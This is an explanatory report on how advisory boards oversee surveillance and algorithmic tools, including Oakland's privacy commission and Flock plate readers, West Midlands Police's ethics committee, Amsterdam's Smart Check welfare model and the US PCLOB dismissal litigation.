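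Hofer sued the city the following month, as an individual and as head of the civil rights group Secure Justice. He asked the court to order the police to release the records and destroy scans more than six months old. In 2019 sheriff's deputies from a neighbouring county had drawn their guns on him and his brother after a camera using the same technology wrongly identified their rental car as stolen.

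Joe Devries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed the trouble on "missteps and misunderstandings" and did not think departments were trying to obstruct the commission. The commission was poorly equipped to check whether he was right. Devries was the only city employee assigned to it, and he had other duties. The bylaws make the City Attorney's office its legal adviser, but Hofer's lawsuit accused that office and the police of obstructing the commission's work. When Hofer asked for volunteers to work with the police on the missing records, no one came forward, and two members privately asked him whether they should resign in protest.

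Seattle had 18 people in its privacy programme at the time, three of them working full-time on its surveillance law. Hofer concluded that the Oakland model could not work without an inspector general, a full-time official who could examine data and question departments on the commission's behalf. He thought civilians should not handle the raw data.

### The Flock Safety cameras

Oakland got a much larger network of plate readers in 2024, when the California Highway Patrol hired Flock Safety to install 480 cameras in the city and on nearby highways and gave Oakland police access to the data. The highway patrol's agreement was ending in 2025, so the police proposed their own two-year contract with Flock for $2.25 million. It would cover about 290 plate readers and add 40 cameras that operators can turn and zoom. Residents and businesses could also connect their own cameras, and Flock would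 store the combined data for 30 days, according to Local News Matters.

The commission considered the plan in October 2025. The Oaklandside's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded* reported that members voted 4–2 to recommend that the council reject the new use policy, which the police needed before they could connect private cameras. Members had learned that police elsewhere had used Flock cameras for immigration-related searches, and that other agencies had searched Oakland's data for federal law enforcement.

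Hofer and another commissioner, Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards. Both objected to what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in the commission as well as the council. The September agenda had listed seven members, so their departure would have left five, the minimum for a quorum, unless the mayor had made new appointments.

The council's Public Safety Committee then postponed its October meeting for three weeks because it lacked a quorum, according to KTVU's *Oakland rallies divided over extension of Flock camera surveillance network*. When it met on November 18, the motion failed in a tie, with Charlene Wang and Ken Houston voting for the contract and Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown voting against. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported that the proposal would not go to the full council.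 The day before the vote, Hofer had sued the city again, alleging that the police had failed to follow their own rules for withholding data from agencies outside California.

The deadlock lasted less than a month. The council's Rules and Legislation Committee, which decides what the full council discusses, put the contract on the December 16 agenda. The council approved it 7–1, with Fife opposed, according to Piedmont Exedra. Brown, who had voted no in November, voted yes. She and Wang had added stronger limits on sharing data outside the state and a plan for five independent audits during the contract.

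The commission's advice wasn't binding, and the council rejected its conclusion. But the council added audits that addressed a weakness the commission had been complaining about since 2021. The public record doesn't show whether the commission's vote, the lawsuits or the residents who packed the November meeting persuaded the council to add them.

### The police and council case

Police officials argued that the cameras helped an understaffed department reduce crime. Oakland had 509 sworn officers, and a study released by the council recommended at least 877. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the council that plate-reader data had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024. Police also reported that carjackings fell from 40 a month to 24 after the cameras arrived, and that homicides fell from 104 in 2023 to 55 in 2025, before the year had ended.

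The arrests and recoveries are more direct evidence, although some might have happened without the cameras. The crime figures compare one period with another, so they can't separate the cameras' effect from that of other causes. Local News Matters points to Ceasefire, a programme that offers services to people involved in violence, as another possible reason for the decline.

Critics cited a 2020 memo in which police reported that fewer than 0.1% of scanned plates matched a vehicle of interest. Nearly all the records therefore concern people the police have no reason to investigate. Even useful readers would have a low match rate, because few cars are stolen or wanted at any one time.

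Urquiza said the department had never shared data directly with an immigration agency. He attributed one reported search on behalf of federal agencies to a highway patrol officer who had broken state law. He added that the Flock contract would end automatically if the company agreed to share data with a federal agency. Janani Ramachandran, a council member who described herself as a sceptic of Flock, thought these and other safeguards were enough, given the city's need for the cameras.

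Houston supported the contract as a "temporary Band-Aid" because business owners and residents across his district had asked for it. An elected member can reasonably give their wishes more weight than the view of four appointed commissioners. City officials also objected to repeated review on practical grounds. The amending ordinance states that departments should not have to keep returning to the council about technology that already has an approved policy. Devries described preparing departments for the commission as "a heavy lift".

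### Five members, five votes

In 2026 the commission became more favourable to the plate readers and almost had too few members to meet. The draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) list five members, all present at the June 4 meeting, and the commission could not have acted if any of them had been absent.

All eight votes that evening were 5–0. The commission found that the benefits of the plate readers outweighed their costs and that civil liberties were safe. It also supported a change that would let the police share plate data with two other city departments investigating illegal dumping, and asked for evidence next year on whether the sharing had helped. The minutes record no discussion of five of the seven reports and requests it considered, including the annual report on drones.

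The apparent reversal of the October vote came on a different question. In October the commission was considering an expansion that would bring in private cameras, while in June it was reviewing a year of existing use. Two of the five members, Byron White and Issac Cheng, were also new, while the other three had been on the commission the previous September. The minutes may be short because the commissioners had read the material carefully beforehand or because they were tired, and nothing in the minutes indicates which.

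The report the commission endorsed recorded about 638 million plate captures in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). At its next meeting, in July, the commission was due to hear allegations that two intelligence-sharing centres had accessed Oakland's Flock data in violation of state law. The agenda for that meeting listed a sixth commissioner, so one member could be absent without preventing a vote. Later that month, a council committee had to decide whether to keep using plate readers and seven other police technologies, all covered in the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports*.

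Meanwhile the city had still not signed the Flock contract eight months after the council authorised officials to do so. The *Oakland Observer*, a local newsletter, told Oakland Review of Books in August that the police had confirmed this. The existing readers were probably still running under the agreement with the highway patrol, while the additional cameras and private feeds were on hold. Nobody had publicly explained the delay. The newsletter mentioned speculation that the city was waiting for the outcome of lawsuits. If so, the right to sue may have delayed the expansion for longer than the commission's vote did.

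### How other cities have used the model

San Diego passed a surveillance law in 2022 and rewrote the law's approval process two years later (San Diego City Council, amending ordinance). The seven members at the November 2025 meeting of the city's Privacy Advisory Board voted unanimously that the City Council should suspend the use of license plate readers until the police made changes, and that both Flock and the police were breaking the surveillance law (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, minutes, 2026).

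The council did end the contract a year later. *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that a council committee voted unanimously in October to advance the cancellation, and the full council approved it unanimously on November 16. *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026) reports that several council members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that a police officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. The timing suggests that this case influenced the council more than the board's advice did. Still, the board had recorded its objections a year earlier, so members who wanted to cancel could draw on them.

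On the same day, the Civilian Oversight Commission in Marin County, north of San Francisco, recommended that the sheriff immediately stop using plate readers, according to *Flock cameras under scrutiny* (Rios Mace, 2026). That commission oversees law enforcement in general, so civilians can review the use of plate readers without a specialist privacy board.

Palm Springs has a weaker version of Oakland's commission. Its police department created a five-member board in August 2026 that includes technology experts and critics of surveillance. The board is supposed to operate independently but reports to the police, and the department did not make the members' names public, according to *Palm Springs Police create citizen oversight board for Flock cameras* (Avila, 2026). Residents therefore cannot check members for conflicts of interest or ask them to explain a decision. The board also lacks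 the Oakland commission's main source of influence, a council that must consider its advice.

Oakland's commission spent two years asking for audits that turned out not to exist. Mountain View, south of San Francisco, ended its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge, Local News Matters reported. The Mountain View case supports Hofer's argument for full-time investigators, because professional auditors can find things that volunteers cannot.

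Neighboring Berkeley has had civilian oversight of its police for more than half a century, but its surveillance law gives civilians less influence than Oakland's does. Under Berkeley's municipal code, the city manager may proceed with a policy review even if the police commission opposes the policy or fails to act, although the council must still approve the policy before the city can use the technology.

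Berkeley's nine-member Police Accountability Board, which over 84% of voters had supported, lost two experienced members in January 2026. In a resignation statement published by the City of Berkeley (2026), Kitty Calavita and Juliet Leftwich accepted that the city would not always follow an advisory board's recommendations, but objected to delays in receiving information, a pattern of reversals, and the withdrawal of policies the city had already agreed to. The Berkeley Scanner's *Police oversight board members resign* (2026) reported that the board had struggled with vacancies for much of its existence and that only four members remained. Under Oakland's fixed quorum of five, a four-member board could not vote.

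## Two European advisory committees: West Midlands Police and Amsterdam's welfare office

Oakland chooses its privacy commissioners mainly for their professional knowledge and reserves no seat for a lay member. Two European committees differ in whether their members bring expertise or personal experience. West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham in England, takes advice on its algorithms from a committee made up largely of experts. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates about a model that scored welfare applications. Both committees could only advise, and they considered specific algorithms before officials decided whether to use them regularly.

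### The West Midlands committee's rules

The chief constable runs West Midlands Police and answers to an elected police and crime commissioner. Together they set up an ethics committee to advise them on the force's Data Analytics Lab, a team of data scientists whose work includes predictive models. The committee's original rules are in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). The commissioner and the force have since updated these terms. They also renamed the committee a panel because they thought "committee" implied that it made decisions.

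The 2019 terms list twelve seats:

- two data scientists
- a human rights expert and a representative of a human rights campaign group
- a senior civil servant with experience of putting policy into practice
- a representative of an organisation that works on crime prevention and social exclusion
- four residents of the West Midlands, who need no particular qualifications
- one senior representative each from the police and the commissioner's office

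The terms also encourage appointing specialists in fields such as ethics and criminology. The four residents come closest to being lay members, but even they must show a strong awareness of discrimination, privacy and other ethical issues.

The commissioner chooses most of the members but needs the chief constable's agreement to appoint them, so the head of the force under review can keep a critic off the committee. The two officials can also remove a member if they reasonably consider it in the public interest and give written reasons. Oakland's rule gives members more protection.

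Five members make a quorum, but they must include the chair, a data scientist, one of the two human rights members and one of the residents. This prevents the committee from making decisions with no outsider present, as an IRB can. It also means that no meeting has a quorum without the chair. If the chair is a thirteenth member and everyone attends independently with probability 0.7, as in the earlier examples, the chance of a quorum is about 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.99, or 57%. Without the requirement for the chair, it would be 82%. Organisers presumably choose dates that suit the chair, so the real risk is smaller, but a deputy who could stand in for the chair would remove most of it.

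The committee gives its advice by consensus, but members can have their dissent recorded. It can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information or, once a project is in use, advise a change of course. The chief constable and commissioner must consider the advice but need not follow it, and ordinarily give reasons when they do not. The terms set no deadline for the advice and do not specify whether the Lab must stop work while the committee waits for information.

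### A model for stalking cases

One of the Lab's projects estimates the probability that a victim or perpetrator of stalking or harassment will later suffer or commit a high-harm crime. The Lab wanted these estimates to help police and other services decide which domestic abuse cases to discuss first at their joint meetings. It considered the existing method, a set of questions about risk, largely unscientific.

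The committee had already sent the model back once, partly because members feared large numbers of false positives and false negatives. When the Lab returned in December 2024, it reported a specificity of 0.95 and a precision of 0.54, according to minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2025). The specificity means the model correctly left unflagged 95% of the people who did not go on to commit a high-harm crime. The precision means 54% of the people it flagged did commit one, and the other 46% were false alarms.

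Neither figure directly shows how many serious cases the model misses, because that also depends on how common those cases are. Suppose it scores 1,000 people, 100 of whom will later suffer or commit a high-harm crime. It wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45 people. If those 45 make up 46% of all flags, the model has flagged about 98 people, 53 of them correctly, and missed 47 of the 100. If 200 of the 1,000 were serious cases, a model with the same specificity and precision would miss about 153. The minutes give no figure for missed cases, although false negatives had been one of the committee's original concerns.

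Members asked how services would use the scores and whether anyone had evaluated the effects of moving resources between cases. The Lab agreed that the model needed real-world testing. The Lab had also tried using a large language model to find warning signs in incident logs, but decided that the small gain in accuracy did not justify the extra labour.

The committee decided it was too early to judge the model. It asked the Lab to include data on victims of child sexual exploitation and to come back after a structured evaluation. The Lab had not yet built the dashboard that would show the scores to other services, so the request could still influence the design. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Data Ethics Panel* (2025) shows that the model was not on the agenda for the next meeting.

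### What the force did with the advice

The committee had less time to influence Andi-Esra, a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police's non-emergency number. A trial version had run for a year, and the force planned to use a new version for every 101 call from December 2024, the month of the meeting. Under questioning, the presenters said they had not formally assessed the chatbot's performance and did not practise the manual fallback. They also could not say whether callers hung up more or less often than with the old menu system, because the force collected no data on this.

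The committee nevertheless advised going ahead with minor amendments. It wanted the chatbot to tell callers at the start that they were not talking to a person, and the force to compare how often callers gave up. The force introduced the notice, according to the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. The report also credits the panel's concerns with redesigns that let callers bypass the chatbot and speak to a human. Callers could already ask for a human by the December meeting, but the panel considered the chatbot several times and may have prompted that option earlier. The report does not mention the comparison of abandoned calls.

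At the same meeting, the force presented software that searches CCTV footage for objects such as red cars. In one case, a person had taken seven days to analyse 24 hours of footage. The software processed the same footage in 26 minutes, a person reviewed the results in 35 minutes, and the software found two sightings that the first reviewer had missed. The presenter thought the police had an ethical responsibility to use the software against less serious crimes too. The committee wanted to restrict it to serious crime and asked for a clearer definition of that term, because wider use could threaten privacy and the right to protest. According to the annual report, these concerns contributed to the policy on the software's use.

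The annual report is the panel's own account of its influence. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) is a more detailed study of the committee, using mixed methods that included 26 interviews. The researchers were not fully independent, because Marion Oswald chairs the committee and Claire Paterson-Young was a member by the time she presented the findings to it in December 2024. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* explains that other members of the research team carried out the interviews and analysis, which reduces the problem of a chair studying her own committee.

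Oswald and colleagues found that the committee helped the Lab anticipate concerns and spot obstacles to implementing projects, but they had more difficulty tracing what happened after it gave its advice. They recommended that projects return to the committee more often after implementation, that the force be more open about how it acts on advice, and that the committee publish an annual report. The 2019 terms had already promised reviews of results and a yearly statement, so the written rules had not ensured that these happened reliably.

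The study also recommended more community representation and criticised the minutes as hard for the public to engage with. A recruitment advert under the committee's new name, copied on the job site Jobijoba, is for members who will represent local communities. The work is voluntary, which could limit who applies, although the panel may consider payments in special circumstances.

Advice also needs to reach someone who can act on it. The 2019 terms gave the force a seat on the committee, but in March 2024 the chair had to ask whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024). An assistant chief constable attended that December and proposed tying the committee's advice more closely to the force's decision-making. He also wanted to bring a wider range of projects to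 the committee, but one member worried that the extra work would make its advice superficial.

### The Copilot error and the future of the committee

In 2025 the force's evidence about supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, cited a match that never took place. The false match came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The panel's annual report for 2024–25 does not mention Copilot, but it describes only selected projects, so the panel may have reviewed the tool without the report mentioning it.

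Under the 2019 terms, the committee advised only on the Lab's projects, which might not include an assistant that staff use for everyday office work. The wider remit proposed in December 2024 covered data technology in general, which could include Copilot. A review might still not have prevented the error, because a committee can recommend that staff check what an assistant writes but cannot check each document itself.

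The gap also limits what the public can find out. In December 2025 West Midlands Police answered a request for a list of its AI projects by referring the requester to the panel's published papers. Those papers would not cover a tool that nobody had brought to the panel.

The UK government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners, which would leave the panel without the official who appoints its chair, chooses most of its members and provides its staff. An elected mayor could take over these tasks and keep the panel's sponsor outside the force, but if the chief constable took them over, the panel would resemble an internal review team. An earlier plan to merge the commissioner's office with the West Midlands mayor's failed in 2024 after the commissioner won a court case, according to the commissioner's minutes from that June. The commissioner and chief constable created the panel by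 agreement and can amend its terms, so its survival depends largely on whether the commissioner's successor wants to keep it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the city hoped to do better. It later gave journalists several versions of its model and data on the results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project.

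When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looked for irregularities and sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check, instead of the caseworker, to make the initial choice of whom to investigate. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection by catching errors before the city paid out money it would later reclaim.

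The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up separate contributions from different characteristics, so staff can see what raised a score. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, describes how employees handled flagged applications. One employee checked whether an application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay the benefit.

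The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn the mistakes of the caseworkers who had chosen those cases. The city therefore tested whether applicants from different groups ran the same risk of a wrongful investigation. The model failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, even though it did not use nationality or gender as inputs.

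The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave less weight in training to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to equivalent cases among Western applicants. The retrained model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that the model could treat these two large groups equally and still discriminate against smaller groups within them, such as migrant women.

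### The Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council's legal basis was Article 47 of the Participation Act, the national welfare law, which requires each municipality to set rules for involving the people the law affects. The Municipality of Amsterdam set its rules in the *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015). The council therefore did not depend on AI legislation such as the EU's duties on deployers.

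The Council had up to 15 members. At least five seats were for welfare clients sitting in a personal capacity, and organisations that represent clients, including trade unions, could fill the rest. The ordinance required the city to ensure that the welfare department did not treat clients worse for being members. Because clients depend on the department under review for their income, they have good reason to want this protection, which members of expert committees seldom need.

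| | West Midlands committee, 2019 terms | Participation Council, 2015 ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The commissioner, usually with the chief constable's agreement | The city's executive, normally from the Council's own nominations |
| Removal | By the commissioner and chief constable together, in the public interest | By the executive, after a request from the Council |
| Quorum | Five, including the chair and three required kinds of member | None in the ordinance |
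| How it reaches decisions | Consensus, with dissent recorded | Left to the Council's own rules |
| Deadline for advice | None | Four weeks, which the Council can extend once by up to four |
| Duty to respond | Officials must consider the advice and ordinarily explain if they reject it | The executive must expressly weigh the advice |

The Council was formally more independent than the West Midlands committee, since it nominated its own members and the executive had no stated power to dismiss one on its own initiative. Its weak point was that the city disregarded late advice, so the Council could not delay a proposal by failing to respond, much as in Oakland.

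City employees presented Smart Check to the Council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that using an algorithm on all welfare applicants was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The Council also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, according to the city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam.

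Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The argument about proportionality was statistical, though emotion may also have played a part. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the model processes the data of 97 honest applicants for every three dishonest ones. The city could reply that caseworkers already examined every application and that the model was supposed to reduce the number of intrusive investigations, but that reply depended on the model working better than the caseworkers.

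### What changed the project and what ended it

The Council's feedback led the city to consider fewer variables and to exclude some that could introduce bias, such as age. The city did not accept the Council's main recommendation, which was to abandon the experiment. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* credits the Council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but does not mention this recommendation.

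The Participation Council stopped taking part in the project after six months, so it had no role when the city retrained the model and planned the pilot. Staying involved might have given it more influence over the details, but could also have suggested that benefit recipients supported the project. Elected politicians did not take up the objection in time either. Members of the city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's letter and shortly before the pilot began. Oakland's commission, by contrast, sends its recommendation directly to the elected members who vote on the technology.

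The pilot began in spring 2023 and lasted about four months. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while a human reviewed the same ones. It flagged more applications than caseworkers did, although the city had designed it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding those that deserved scrutiny. Bias also returned in a different form, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, as caseworkers had done. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not tested for.

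These results undermined the city's case for the model, but the sample was small for measuring bias. If the Council's figure of 3% held in the pilot, only about 48 of the applications were fraudulent. The model looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the number of relevant cases was probably higher. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended Smart Check in November 2023 because of the pilot's results. He later explained that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The Council's objection had changed the system's inputs at least 18 months earlier. The Council may have made Groot Wassink more wary of criticism, but he did not give its objection as a reason for ending the project.

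The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Its officials can argue that they acted as a careful deployer should. They chose a model people could inspect, tested it for bias, tried it on a limited number of applications and stopped when it failed. Their tests also exposed bias among caseworkers that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending it meant relying on those caseworkers again. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

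Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the Council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the distrust that recipients faced. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The register entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still gives greater accuracy and more equal treatment as advantages, although in the pilot the model was not more accurate and showed new bias.

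### What experts and affected people contributed

The West Midlands members asked about error rates, fallback systems and plans for evaluation, and most of their advice consisted of conditions. The Participation Council asked whether the city should score applicants at all. Experts can ask that question too, and the West Midlands committee could recommend rejection. But a committee that sees a series of projects from the same team may find it easier to improve each one than to oppose it.

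Membership is only one possible reason for the difference. The Council reviewed a system that would directly affect its own members, whereas the West Midlands committee considered several tools with different risks. Benefit recipients could see without technical training that most applicants were honest, but they would have needed the test data, and probably a statistician's help, to discover that the first model was biased against migrants and the later one against Dutch nationals.

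Amsterdam abolished the Council before trying to combine the two kinds of knowledge in it. The executive proposed the abolition in December 2023, weeks after Smart Check ended, and the elected city council agreed the following month. An evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. For the next year, the city was to consult client organisations without a formal council.

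The new council has six to twelve members and less control over its membership than the Participation Council it replaced. Under the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the executive chose the first members and appoints a non-voting chair. When a seat becomes vacant, a selection committee split equally between the city and the new council nominates a candidate. The executive can dismiss a member for poor performance or other serious reasons without a request from the council. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says gives other people a turn. However, the new council has six weeks to give advice and gets more help from city staff, who explain policy questions and draft documents according to the members' wishes.

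In October 2025, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) also opened membership to former clients and people with relevant expertise. The city aims to have at least six members who are current clients or represent client organisations, so people chosen for their expertise or past experience could fill up to half of a full council.

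## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the loss of its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews what US federal agencies do to prevent terrorism, including secret surveillance programmes. Its remit covers AI that agencies use for that purpose, and some advocates have proposed it as the model for overseeing AI in national security generally. In January 2025 President Donald Trump stopped the board from acting by dismissing three of its members, whereas Amsterdam had to repeal an ordinance to abolish its Participation Council.

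### The board's rules and powers

The board originated in a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Congress set it up in its present form in 2007. Congress wanted someone outside the intelligence agencies to examine their surveillance programmes because people seldom learn that an agency has watched them, and official secrecy hinders those who sue.

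The president appoints the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The law calls for expertise in privacy and civil liberties, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. No seat is reserved for a lay member. Only the chair works full-time. Members serve six-year terms and can stay for up to a year afterwards, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). According to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties*, they cannot work for the executive branch, which makes them civilian members.

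Three members make a quorum, and all three can come from one party, so the board can act with nobody from the other party present. The West Midlands committee avoided a similar problem by listing the kinds of member who had to attend. The party limit also does little to protect the quorum from a hostile president. If three members belong to the opposing party, the president can end the quorum by dismissing them, since at most two members would remain.

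The board has better access to information than Oakland's commission or the West Midlands committee. It can see agencies' documents, including classified ones, talk to their staff, and take a dispute over access to the head of the agency. To get records from a private company, it needs a subpoena through the Attorney General, who serves the president. It reports to Congress and must publish as much as secrecy rules allow. But it cannot order an agency to change or stop anything, and covert operations are outside its remit.

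Its advice has still mattered. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the board examined the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case in which the programme had prevented an attack or provided unique value. Congress banned such collection in 2015. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, it did so in response to these findings. Public reaction to the disclosures must also have contributed, but few other outsiders could have checked the agencies' claims against classified files.

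### From four members to one

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, the White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign. They were the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, along with Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, according to Axios' *White House asks key government privacy watchdogs to resign* (2025). The White House then dismissed all three. One seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

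Even without the dismissals, the board would probably have lost its quorum a year later. Franklin had only two days left to serve, according to CFJC Today's *Federal judge blocks Trump’s firing of two Democratic members of privacy oversight*. Felten's term ended that month, and he could stay until January 2026 at the latest. The board would have had three members for a year and then two, unless Trump nominated someone and the Senate agreed. Removal protection can therefore preserve a quorum only until members' terms run out. Congress probably could not copy Oakland's rule that lets the council fill a seat the mayor leaves empty, because the Constitution has the president make the most senior federal appointments, with the Senate's consent.

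LeBlanc and Felten, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued in February. They alleged that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep information from Congress, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on May 21. He accepted that the statute does not explicitly limit dismissals, but inferred a limit from the board's structure and purpose. An unlimited power to dismiss members, he wrote, would leave them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). He ordered the board to treat both as members, which nominally restored its quorum.

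Less than six weeks later, on July 1, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges reasoned that the members report only to the president, who can generally dismiss such officials at will unless Congress has very clearly provided otherwise. The Supreme Court had occasionally inferred a limit on dismissal where a statute was silent, but only for bodies that decide cases. PCLOB analyses and advises, so the exception did not apply. LeBlanc and Felten objected that their removal would leave the board unable to do its statutory work. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had recently heard similar arguments about two other boards and had let those dismissals stand during the litigation.

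In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump had dismissed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, although the law allowed removal only for the three reasons listed in FERC's statute. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*.

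The Supreme Court overruled the precedent 6–3 on June 29, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and that the Constitution gives all such power to the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of ignoring precedent and misreading history. FERC commissioners' protection from removal is therefore doubtful too. The decision concerns the president's powers, so it does not affect Oakland's rule that the council can remove privacy commissioners only for cause.

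The PCLOB appeal was apparently still undecided on November 13, 2026, when Hannah James of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, urged the court to protect the board's independence (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered the administration's attempt to remove members of two government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

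A court win for LeBlanc would no longer restore the quorum. His term runs until January 2028, but Felten's extra year has expired. The board would have only two members, LeBlanc and Williams, one too few to act, unless the Senate confirmed someone else.

### Whether a board that only advises has executive power

To win, LeBlanc must show both that Congress limited the president's power to dismiss PCLOB members and that the Constitution allows Congress to do so for a board of this kind.

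The constitutional argument depends on how broadly *Slaughter* applies. Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress have no executive power. The opinion gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office during a lawsuit over Trump's attempt to dismiss her.

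Unlike the FTC, PCLOB does not enforce laws, issue binding rules or decide cases, and much of its work is informing Congress. Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Eleven members of Congress had already argued in the appeal that the 2007 law put the board outside White House control and expanded its duties to Congress, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will, US lawmakers* (2025).

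The government can answer that Congress placed the board in the executive branch, had the president appoint its members and told it to advise the president as well. Roberts added that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the president. The government also has a democratic argument, because voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and the D.C. Circuit judges held that protecting the president's appointees from dismissal breaks a link between them and the public. That argument is weaker for PCLOB than for the FTC, because a president who disagrees with the board can ignore its advice.

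The statutory argument looks harder for LeBlanc. In August 2025 the Justice Department told the appeals court that Congress had significantly rewritten the statute in 2007 and would have put any limit on removal in the text, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). LeBlanc and Felten argued in September that Congress had introduced fixed, staggered terms and deleted language under which members served at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's summary of their brief, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). Both readings are plausible, but the three judges who suspended Walton's order wanted an explicit limit on removal, and the statute has none. They were only predicting who would win, so the judges who decide the appeal could disagree.

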